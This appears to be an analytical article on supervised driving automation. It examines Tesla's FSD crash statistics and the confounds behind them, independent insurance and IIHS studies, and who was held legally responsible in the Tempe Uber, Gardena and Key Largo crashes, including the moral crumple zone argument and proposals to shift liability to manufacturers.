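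Waymo eventually built such cars. In July 2026 IIHS reported that their crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers. This supports Google's decision, but other carmakers cannot easily follow it, because telling drivers that they may stop watching does not make Level 2 software safe without supervision. Ford plans to launch a Level 3 system in 2028 that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, according to ArcaMax. Drivers would no longer have to monitor the road constantly, but the system would have to bring them back to driving after they had been doing something else.

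### Safety drivers in test fleets

Developers still need people to supervise cars that are not ready to drive alone. Waymo puts trained employees behind the wheel when it tests in new cities, and removes them once it judges the cars ready.

Tesla has supervised some of its robotaxis from the front passenger seat. When it opened its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee sat there with controls for stopping the car but no steering wheel or brake pedal. This person could watch the road as well as a safety driver, but had fewer ways to avoid a collision. Stopping is useful if the car is about to run a red light, but may not help if it drifts towards oncoming traffic.

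Tesla later moved the employee to the driver's seat for trips that included highways, where higher speeds leave less time to correct a mistake. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla did not have permission to run a driverless service, employees sat at the wheel from the start. In January 2026 Tesla began offering some rides in Austin with no employee in the car, so passengers on those rides depended on the software to handle emergencies in which an employee could previously have stepped in.

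## Do cars with supervised automation crash less often?

Nobody has reliably shown that cars with supervised automation crash less often than other cars, or more often. According to Tesla, cars using FSD have about an eighth as many serious crashes per mile as the average American car, but most of that gap comes from comparing different kinds of crashes, cars and roads. When Tesla compares its own cars on the same types of road, those using FSD have about half as many serious crashes as those not using it. Drivers choose when to switch FSD on, though, so the difference may partly reflect the conditions in which they use it. Independent studies of other carmakers' systems have found no clear benefit.

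The best argument for supervised automation starts from the fact that supervisors' attention lapses. Drivers of ordinary cars look at their phones too, and then nothing is steering. With automation on, a lapse leads to a crash only if the car also makes a mistake at that moment. A car with an inattentive supervisor could therefore crash less often than an attentive driver alone. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application for European approval, similarly argues that the driver's ability to take over is part of the system's safety, so regulators should not judge FSD only on how well it drives.

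NHTSA's review of 956 crashes cannot settle the question, which depends on crash rates, and these are hard to compare fairly.

### Where the eightfold figure comes from

Electrek reported that Tesla's safety page in 2026 listed one major collision per 5.3 million miles on FSD and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. The FSD figure came from 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. By November Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company.

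Tesla counts a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or another restraint that can fire only once. For the US average, Tesla divides the miles driven by all vehicles by a federal estimate of the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. Many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. Tesla says the tow-away data was the closest match among the federal databases it considered.

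A Reuters investigation of May 2026, republished by Carrier Management (2026), found that the same federal data recorded airbag deployments. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, used them to recalculate an earlier Tesla claim that cars on FSD or Autopilot went ten times as far between crashes, the advantage fell to about three times. He did not conclude that FSD was three times safer, because the comparison had other flaws. Ten of the 11 researchers who reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters called the statistics misleading marketing.

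Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. On its website, Tesla concedes that its assumptions may raise or lower its figure for the US average, but it calls the benefit "clear and undeniable" because, it says, Teslas using FSD also do better than Teslas driven manually.

The crash rate of those manually driven Teslas shows how much of the eightfold gap is unrelated to FSD. The rates below, except the US average, are calculated from the dossier's North American data for January to October 2025.

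| | Miles per major collision |
| --- | --- |
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 660,000 |
| Older Teslas without active safety features, driven manually | 850,000 |
| Teslas with active safety features, driven manually | 2.0 million |
| Teslas using FSD | 5.0 million |

By Tesla's method, a person driving a Tesla without FSD but with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings, is three times safer than average. Some of that advantage comes from the mismatched crash definitions and some from the cars, which Reuters reported are 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 for all US vehicles. For someone deciding whether to switch on FSD, the relevant comparison is with driving the same car manually.

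### A system that does nothing

Crash rates also depend on the type of road. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers have one crash per five million miles on highways and one per million miles on other roads, whether or not they use a certain system. The system has no effect on crashes, but if drivers use it mostly on highways and drive mostly on other roads without it, they will have fewer crashes per mile with it.

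| | Highway miles | Other miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System on | 80 million | 20 million | 16 + 20 = 36 | 0.36 |
| System off | 40 million | 60 million | 8 + 60 = 68 | 0.68 |

The useless system appears to cut crashes by 47 percent.

The FSD data have a milder version of this problem. Highways made up 63 percent of FSD miles in the dossier, compared with 46 percent of the miles in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Comparing crash rates separately for each type of road removes this effect.

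| Road | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual with active safety | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Arterial (main through road) | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |

Across all roads, cars using FSD had a 61 percent lower crash rate than manually driven cars. If the manually driven cars had covered FSD's mix of roads at their own crash rates, they would have had about 750 major collisions. The cars using FSD had 382, which is 49 percent fewer.

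FSD's advantage in Tesla's European figures also shrinks after adjustment. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 12 collisions in 102 million kilometres on FSD and 627 in 1,296 million kilometres driven manually, which makes the manual rate 4.1 times the FSD rate. Matching the share of highway driving reduces that ratio to about 3.4. Because there were only 12 collisions on FSD, the true ratio could be anywhere from about two to more than six through chance alone.

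### Who switches it on, and who switches it off

Halving serious crashes would be a large benefit, but Tesla warns in the dossier that its figures are "not ... causal estimates", because it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty. Drivers often switch assistance off where it feels unsafe, so FSD may be used for the easier miles within each type of road.

The cars also differ, since Tesla limited its FSD figures to cars with Hardware 4, a recent version of its computer and cameras, but describes no such limit for the manually driven cars. Drivers who choose FSD may also be safer or more dangerous than those who don't. For these differences to explain the whole result, the miles driven on FSD would have to be about half as risky to begin with as manual miles on the same types of road. That would be a big difference, but it is possible.

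Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's reporting rules use 30 seconds. If a driver takes over because FSD has put her in danger and crashes six seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual. This lowers FSD's reported crash rate and raises the rate for manual driving.

This probably matters less than the choice of roads. A five-second window would usually include crashes like those at emergency scenes, where Autopilot disengaged just before impact. It would miss about a fifth of the accidental-override crashes that NHTSA examined in detail.

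Tesla also receives no data on some crashes. NHTSA found that the company mostly receives data only on crashes that set off airbags, seat-belt tensioners or similar devices, and only if the car has a signal and a working antenna. Airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. These gaps also affect manually driven Teslas, so they matter less for the comparison within Tesla's fleet, which they would bias only if FSD changed the kinds of crashes people have.

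Tesla's "minor" category includes some of the collisions its other category leaves out, but generally only if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A two-tonne car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 40 mph slows by only about 2 km/h from the impact. Unless a restraint or a protective bonnet fired, that crash might not be in either category, even if the pedestrian died.

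Even a perfect comparison could not show how often cars using FSD would crash if drivers stopped watching, because FSD's record leaves out the crashes that attentive drivers prevented by taking over. Elon Musk nevertheless told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla would look closely at the safety statistics and then allow drivers to "text and drive, essentially". Six months later, Tesla had not done so.

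### The 40 percent claim

When NHTSA closed its first Autopilot inquiry in January 2017, it reported that Teslas' crash rate had dropped by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer, from 1.3 airbag deployments per million miles to 0.8. NHTSA compared the periods before and after the software became available, not miles driven with Autosteer on and off.

Quality Control Systems Corporation, a small research firm, sued for the data and published a reanalysis in 2019. For many of the cars, NHTSA had no complete record of the miles driven before installation. Counting crashes but leaving out miles makes the crash rate before installation look too high. Among the 5,714 cars with complete mileage records, out of almost 44,000, the crash rate rose by 59 percent after installation.

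The reanalysis removed the basis for the 40 percent claim. It does not show that Autosteer caused crashes, because the cars with complete records were a small and possibly unusual group with few crashes. NHTSA itself had said in 2018 that it had not assessed Autosteer's effectiveness.

### What insurers and IIHS found

Independent researchers usually can't tell whether a system was on during a crash, so they compare cars that have it with similar cars that don't. This avoids the bias from drivers choosing to use the system where driving is easier, but it makes any effect harder to detect. If drivers used a system for a tenth of their miles and it halved their crashes on those miles, total crashes would fall by only 5 percent.

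In December 2019, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which works with IIHS and analyses insurance claims, reported early evidence that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes (HLDI, 2019). But its 2021 studies of Nissan and BMW cars found no additional benefit from either company's Level 2 system. Warnings and emergency braking cut claims for damage to other people's property by 8 percent in the Nissans and 13 percent in the BMWs, according to IIHS (2024).

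The insurance claims that HLDI studied included low-speed bumps in places where few people use these systems. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) therefore examined police-reported crashes in 17 states of the kinds that the systems might prevent. Compared with Nissan Rogues that had no crash avoidance features, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes on highways, and Rogues with only collision warning and emergency braking had 49 percent fewer.

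Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had lower crash rates than those without it, but the difference was just as large on slower roads, where drivers would seldom have the system on. Something else about the cars or their owners was therefore probably responsible. Headlights may be part of the explanation, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones and the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark. BMW's system had no significant effect on lane-departure crashes.

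The Nissan result is a reason for caution about Tesla's figures, because it shows that a large apparent benefit can persist where drivers hardly use the system. Cicchino also cites a reanalysis by Noah Goodall, who adjusted Tesla's older Autopilot figures for highway driving and found that crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported. A study of General Motors cars found no meaningful difference in highway crash risk between those with and without Super Cruise.

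Some evidence points the other way. In another study Cicchino cites, Cadillac drivers were less likely to brake hard with Super Cruise on than when driving manually in similar conditions. That suggests smoother driving, but drivers also don't brake hard when they fail to notice a hazard, such as a stopped truck.

### No benefit shown, no harm shown

On 31 March 2026 the NTSB met to consider the two fatal BlueCruise crashes. *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren't actually safer* (Funk, 2026) paraphrases NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy as saying that hands-free systems are convenient but don't improve safety. She was more cautious in her prepared text, *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, where she called the evidence for partial automation "not as promising" as the evidence for emergency braking. She added that she avoids lane centring in her own Subaru because she knows she will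 get distracted.

Homendy relied on the IIHS study, which she said demonstrated that these systems did not lower crash rates. Cicchino concluded only that there was "no convincing evidence" that they did. Both systems in her study required hands on the wheel, and the cars dated from 2013 to 2019. The study is a good reason not to sell Level 2 automation as a safety feature, but it cannot rule out a benefit from newer systems.

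These studies don't show harm either. If Level 2 systems had greatly increased crashes, researchers would probably have seen it in the Nissan, BMW and General Motors data, though they could have missed a small increase. The fatal crashes show that automation can contribute to some deaths, but it could still prevent others. Even a lower overall crash rate would not excuse weak driver monitoring, because the same car might crash even less with better monitoring.

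### Data that would settle it

NHTSA's main source of crash reports is its 2021 Standing General Order. In 2025 the agency stopped requiring companies to report Level 2 crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed, and it gave them five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. Companies still had to report deaths, hospital trips, airbag deployments and collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. The change reduced paperwork, but it also ended the reporting of crashes that researchers would need to compare Teslas with the national count of towed vehicles.

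The order does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive, so crash rates cannot be calculated from its data alone. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted a record 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal, but FSD mileage had also been growing quickly. Motorhead argues that crashes have grown faster than miles, but notes that city driving rose from 36 to 42 percent of FSD miles in about a year. At the 2025 crash rates in Tesla's dossier, that shift would raise the overall rate by about 7 percent even if FSD got no worse.

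In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal cited the Reuters investigation and urged NHTSA to require reporting of miles travelled, numbers of vehicles, road types, operating conditions and the methods behind public safety claims. In their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they also objected that Tesla regularly redacts details of its crash reports. NHTSA has described the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies. That description is fair, but the public is left dependent on Tesla's own statistics. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tesla also presented its self-published figures to authorities in Sweden and the Netherlands.

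Better reporting would not solve the problem that drivers choose when to use FSD. Tesla could avoid it by offering free access to a random half of a group of owners who had not bought FSD, then comparing all the crashes in each half, including those in which FSD was off or had been switched off before impact. Suppose each half had 100,000 cars, each driven 12,000 miles a year. At roughly the current rate for manually driven Teslas, the half without FSD would have about 600 major collisions. If the other half used FSD for a third of their miles and it halved their rate of major collisions on those miles, they would have about 500, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Tesla has more than three million cars in the United States, so it could run this trial in a year.

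## Who was held responsible for the crashes?

Prosecutors charged only the safety driver over Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe. Uber settled with her family and faced no criminal case. A California court convicted a Tesla driver whose car had killed two people in Gardena, but prosecutors did not charge Tesla. In a lawsuit over a third crash, in Key Largo, Florida, jurors assigned 67 percent of the blame to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla, which is appealing.

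| Crash | Outcome for the supervisor | Outcome for the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tempe, March 2018 | Pleaded guilty to endangerment; three years' supervised probation | No criminal charge; settled with the family |
| Key Largo, April 2019 | 67% of the fault; settled before the trial | 33% of the fault; must pay about $243 million unless its appeal succeeds |
| Gardena, December 2019 | Pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter; two years' probation | No criminal charge |

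### The decision not to charge Uber

Uber settled with Herzberg's family ten days after the crash. Fortune (2018) pointed out that this avoided a court precedent on who is liable when an automated car kills someone. Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, later argued that Uber had wanted to keep damaging documents out of court. That is possible, but Uber had other reasons to settle quickly, since its car had killed a pedestrian and the crash was on video. Herzberg's husband and daughter also sued the city of Tempe over the brick area on the median.

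Prosecutors took almost a year to decide whether Uber was criminally liable. The county attorney's office in Maricopa County, where Tempe is located, had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber. It passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, according to Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019). Yavapai's county attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation".

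Polk gave no reasons. She may have thought that Arizona law did not cover Uber's conduct, or that the evidence was too weak. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told NPR that the letter did not exonerate Uber and revealed little about other developers' liability. Prosecutors could still have charged individual managers, according to WAMC's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car* (2019), but they never did.

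After Polk cleared Uber, Maricopa County no longer had a conflict of interest, so she sent the case back there. She recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, because the video probably did not show the scene accurately. Her decision about Uber came eight months before the NTSB published its findings on the company's safety practices.

### The case against Vasquez

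A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty in September 2020, according to KJZZ's *Negligent Homicide Charges Filed In Tempe Self-Driving Uber Death* (2020). To convict her, prosecutors would have had to prove that she deviated grossly from the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation.

Her lawyers argued that "the same situation" meant supervising an automated car, and that prosecutors had wrongly let the grand jury compare her with an ordinary driver. They also argued that her distraction could not be a gross deviation, because the NTSB had called it a typical effect of automation complacency.

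The first point is good, since a supervisor has different work to do and different habits to resist. The second is weaker, because a jury can find texting while driving grossly careless even though many people do it. However, the NTSB's finding, which the grand jury never heard, could have made jurors less willing to see Vasquez as unusually reckless.

Kratter and Morrison pointed out that the grand jury had also not heard that Uber had removed the second employee and switched off Volvo's emergency braking, or that one of its technical programme managers had warned a detective, in a 48-minute call, about the company's attitude to safety. Most of this evidence concerns Uber's guilt more than the driver's. Their claim that she had been reading work messages, not watching television, mattered more to the charge. Prosecutors replied that they did not have to present every alternative theory to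 a grand jury, and a judge refused to send the case back, according to ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash* (2022).

On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment. In Arizona this means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, and prosecutors do not have to prove the defendant caused a death. The judge imposed three years of supervised probation and ordered her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses, according to Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023). Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. The offence was "undesignated", so the court could later classify it as a misdemeanour.

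At the hearing, prosecutor Tiffany Brady said that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). That was the only job of the safety drivers Uber used after the crash, but Vasquez also had to log events on a tablet and, if her lawyers are right, follow messages from headquarters.

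The county attorney, Rachel Mitchell, took a similar view to Brady's, saying that safety must be a driver's first priority whatever technology the car has (*Driver of Uber vehicle involved in death of woman in Tempe*, 2023). But *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. Vasquez, however, needed to respond instantly only because she looked up so late.

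### Manslaughter in Gardena

In December 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people. The Tesla's driver faced vehicular manslaughter charges in 2022, in what was believed to be the first felony case against a motorist using partial automation, Newsday reported. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation, according to the Associated Press.

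At an earlier hearing, a Tesla engineer testified that the car had sensed a hand on the steering wheel. The driver had therefore apparently passed Autopilot's check on his attention, as most of the drivers in NHTSA's later review did. The car's data also showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. Passing this check was no defence to manslaughter, because the law requires a driver to control the car safely whether or not it warns him.

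### How a jury divided the fault

On 25 April 2019, eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

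McGee settled with Angulo and with Benavides's family. Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement (Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*). The case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, went to a federal jury in Miami.

Tesla blamed McGee alone. Its best evidence was that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, so he had chosen the car's speed himself. A driver in an ordinary car who bent down for a phone could have crashed in the same way. The plaintiffs answered that Autopilot's design had encouraged his inattention. A driver is less likely to bend down for a phone in a car he has to steer. Tesla also let him use Autosteer on a road with a junction, contrary to its own manual.

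In August 2025 the jury accepted part of both arguments, assigning 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) calls the result a major vindication of the plaintiffs' theory and a warning that blaming the driver may not work with juries, though this jury still assigned most of the responsibility to the driver.

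Most of the award against Tesla is punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate for harm. The jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The two compensation awards total $42.6 million, Tesla's 33 percent share of about $129 million in compensation.

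Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. It argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" and that it had not acted with the disregard for life that Florida requires for punitive damages, Carscoops reported. Bloom refused in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had offered no new arguments.

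Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber and other business groups have asked the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the judgment or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court multiplied only Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. If it multiplied the full $129 million, the limit would be $387 million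 and the punitive award would not change.

Federal law keeps NTSB reports out of civil suits for damages, so jurors in cases like this may not see the most thorough account of a crash. If Herzberg's family had sued Uber, their lawyers could not have shown jurors the board's findings about the disabled automatic braking and the unwatched video of drivers. They would have had to establish the same facts through witnesses, experts and Uber's own documents. The rule does not cover criminal cases, so Vasquez's lawyers could base their motion on the board's report.

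### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) brought a case against Tesla over its advertising, which did not require proof that anyone had crashed. The DMV objected to the product names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to a claim on Tesla's website that the system was designed to make trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat.

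After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found the names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. The judge wrote that the name "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

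The DMV adopted the findings in December but softened the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of Full Self-Driving. It stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the agency confirmed there would be no suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

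Tesla complied, but the same month it asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*).

The ruling weakens Tesla's argument that it told drivers plainly what their job was, because the company also advertised something close to the opposite. But it does not establish that the names caused any particular crash, since a driver can know that the car needs supervision and still reach for a phone.

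### The argument for blaming the supervisor

The argument for blaming Vasquez has four premises:

1. She accepted the task of supervising the car.
2. She knew the rules.
3. She could have done what the task required.
4. She chose not to.

The first premise, that the driver accepted the role, is largely true. Vasquez took a paid job and trained for it. Her lawyers say she did not know that Volvo's emergency braking was off or that Uber's software could not handle pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. If so, she did not know how much depended on her. But Uber had trained its safety drivers to watch for such pedestrians, and someone whose job is to catch a prototype's mistakes should not need to be told in advance what they will be. Tesla owners accept the role less formally, sometimes without reading the manual.

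The second premise also has good evidence, since Uber banned phone use in writing. But Kratter and Morrison claimed that Uber reprimanded safety drivers who did not answer work messages promptly. A driver alone in a moving car could not have obeyed both rules.

The third premise can mean that Vasquez could have left her phone alone, or that she could have stayed fully alert through months of uneventful laps. The first is almost certainly true, and if she had been watching the road, she would probably have had time to brake. The second is much less certain, for her or for anyone else. The crash findings support the premise in the first sense, which is enough to blame her for what she did that night but would not be enough to blame a safety driver who had been facing the road and failed to notice Herzberg.

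The evidence strongly supports the fourth premise in Vasquez's case. She put a phone by the console before leaving the garage and repeatedly looked down. If her lawyers' account is right, she had a better reason for looking at a phone, but she still did it on purpose. The premise also fits McGee, who bent down for his phone. The evidence is weaker for the driver in Williston, because investigators never found out what he was doing.

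These premises justify blaming Vasquez but do not show that she deserves all the blame, because another person's choices may also have been necessary for the crash.

### The reply: blame the designer

The argument for holding Uber responsible is that it assigned Vasquez a task that people are known to do badly, removed safeguards that could have caught her failure, and could foresee that some safety drivers would fail.

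Research on monitoring supports the first of these claims. The second has the strongest evidence, since Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking and stopped assigning a colleague to the passenger seat. The third is hard to dispute because Uber had already caught other safety drivers breaking its phone ban.

For Tesla, the second claim needs rewording. Tesla declined to add safeguards that the NTSB had asked for in 2017, such as restricting Autopilot to suitable roads. This is a less obvious fault than removing a colleague or disabling another company's brakes, and the business groups' objection in *Benavides* is aimed at it. The case for foreseeability is at least as strong, because Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might be inattentive.

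The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because each supervisor may be able to avoid a lapse even when the company can be almost sure that somebody will have one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company employs 100 safety drivers and each has a 2 percent chance of a serious lapse in any month. The chance that none of them lapses that month is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent. Any driver who lapses could have behaved better, but the company should expect at least one lapse in most months and design for it.

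A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a company, as the *Benavides* jury did when it assigned about two-thirds to the driver. A criminal court cannot divide guilt this way. It can consider the company's failings when it sentences the driver, but it cannot punish the company unless prosecutors charge it too.

### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez may have become what Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, the human operator may absorb the moral and legal blame despite having had only limited control over the system, which protects the technology and its makers.

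Elish developed the idea from earlier accidents, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Official and public accounts of both emphasised the operators' errors, although the machinery had given them confusing information or handed them control in difficult conditions. In her account, this can happen without anyone planning it, simply because the operator is the nearest person and the operator's mistake is the easiest to see.

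Vasquez, the safety driver, was the only defendant in the Tempe case, although Uber's engineers and managers had decided, without giving her a say, how hard the car could brake, what it would warn her about and whether she worked alone.

One objection to Elish's description is that the safety driver had a great deal of control over the car in the seconds before the crash. Touching the brake would have switched off Uber's software, and nobody else could have stopped the car then. Her situation therefore differs from that of an operator whose instruments mislead him. Elish's description is more accurate about her control over the design of her job than about her control over the car.

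The crumple zone idea can also be applied too broadly, because operators sometimes deserve the blame they get. A drunk driver, for example, is still to blame for a crash even if her car was steering. Showing that blame has fallen on the wrong person requires a separate account of who deserved it. The four premises supply part of that account for Vasquez, and they suggest that prosecutors were right to hold her responsible for something. The stronger criticism of the prosecutors is that they held no one else responsible.

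Another concern is that supervisors would have less reason to watch the road if they expected the company to take all the blame. This concern is valid but limited, because the threat of prosecution and the danger to their own lives have not kept every driver attentive. Companies, however, can respond to liability by changing every car they make.

### Moving the legal duty to manufacturers

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, want to make it easier to hold manufacturers responsible. Someone suing a carmaker now usually has to prove that the design was defective, which takes expert witnesses and years of litigation. The *Benavides* verdict came more than six years after the crash.

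Widen and Koopman propose that the law treat the automation as a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human driver, and hold the manufacturer liable when the computer driver is negligent. Jurors would ask whether a careful human would have driven that way, so in the Tempe case they would not have needed to decide whether discarding Herzberg's earlier positions was a software defect. A human driver who had an object in view for more than five seconds and still hit it at 39 mph would have to explain why.

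Responsibility is harder to assign when a person and an automated system share the driving. *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023) proposes limiting a manufacturer's ability to blame a person who had no fair chance to prevent the crash. For example, a person asked to take over would get a minimum time to respond before becoming liable. That would help when the car asks early, but in most of the crashes investigators studied, the car made no useful request. A court would still have to decide whether the driver should have noticed the danger unprompted.

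Britain has adopted part of this approach. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how a car drives itself, and makes a company responsible instead. This applies only to cars the government has authorised as self-driving, so it would not protect a driver supervising a Level 2 system. A Florida bill would instead have limited manufacturers' liability for driver assistance, but it died in committee in March 2026, according to iFeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

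Opponents of greater liability fear that it will discourage useful technology. The three attorneys general make this argument against excessive punitive damages in their brief in the *Benavides* appeal. It is a stronger argument against punitive damages than against compensation, because a company that has to compensate people for the harm its design causes can still profit from a system whose benefits exceed that harm. An additional $200 million penalty might deter companies from offering even a system that saves lives, although nobody has reliably shown that Level 2 systems save lives.

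A new duty would change more for Tesla than for Uber. Vasquez was Uber's employee, and employers generally have to pay for harm their employees negligently cause at work, so blaming her would have done little to protect Uber from a civil suit. Tesla's drivers are its customers, and any fault a jury assigns to the driver can reduce the compensation Tesla owes.
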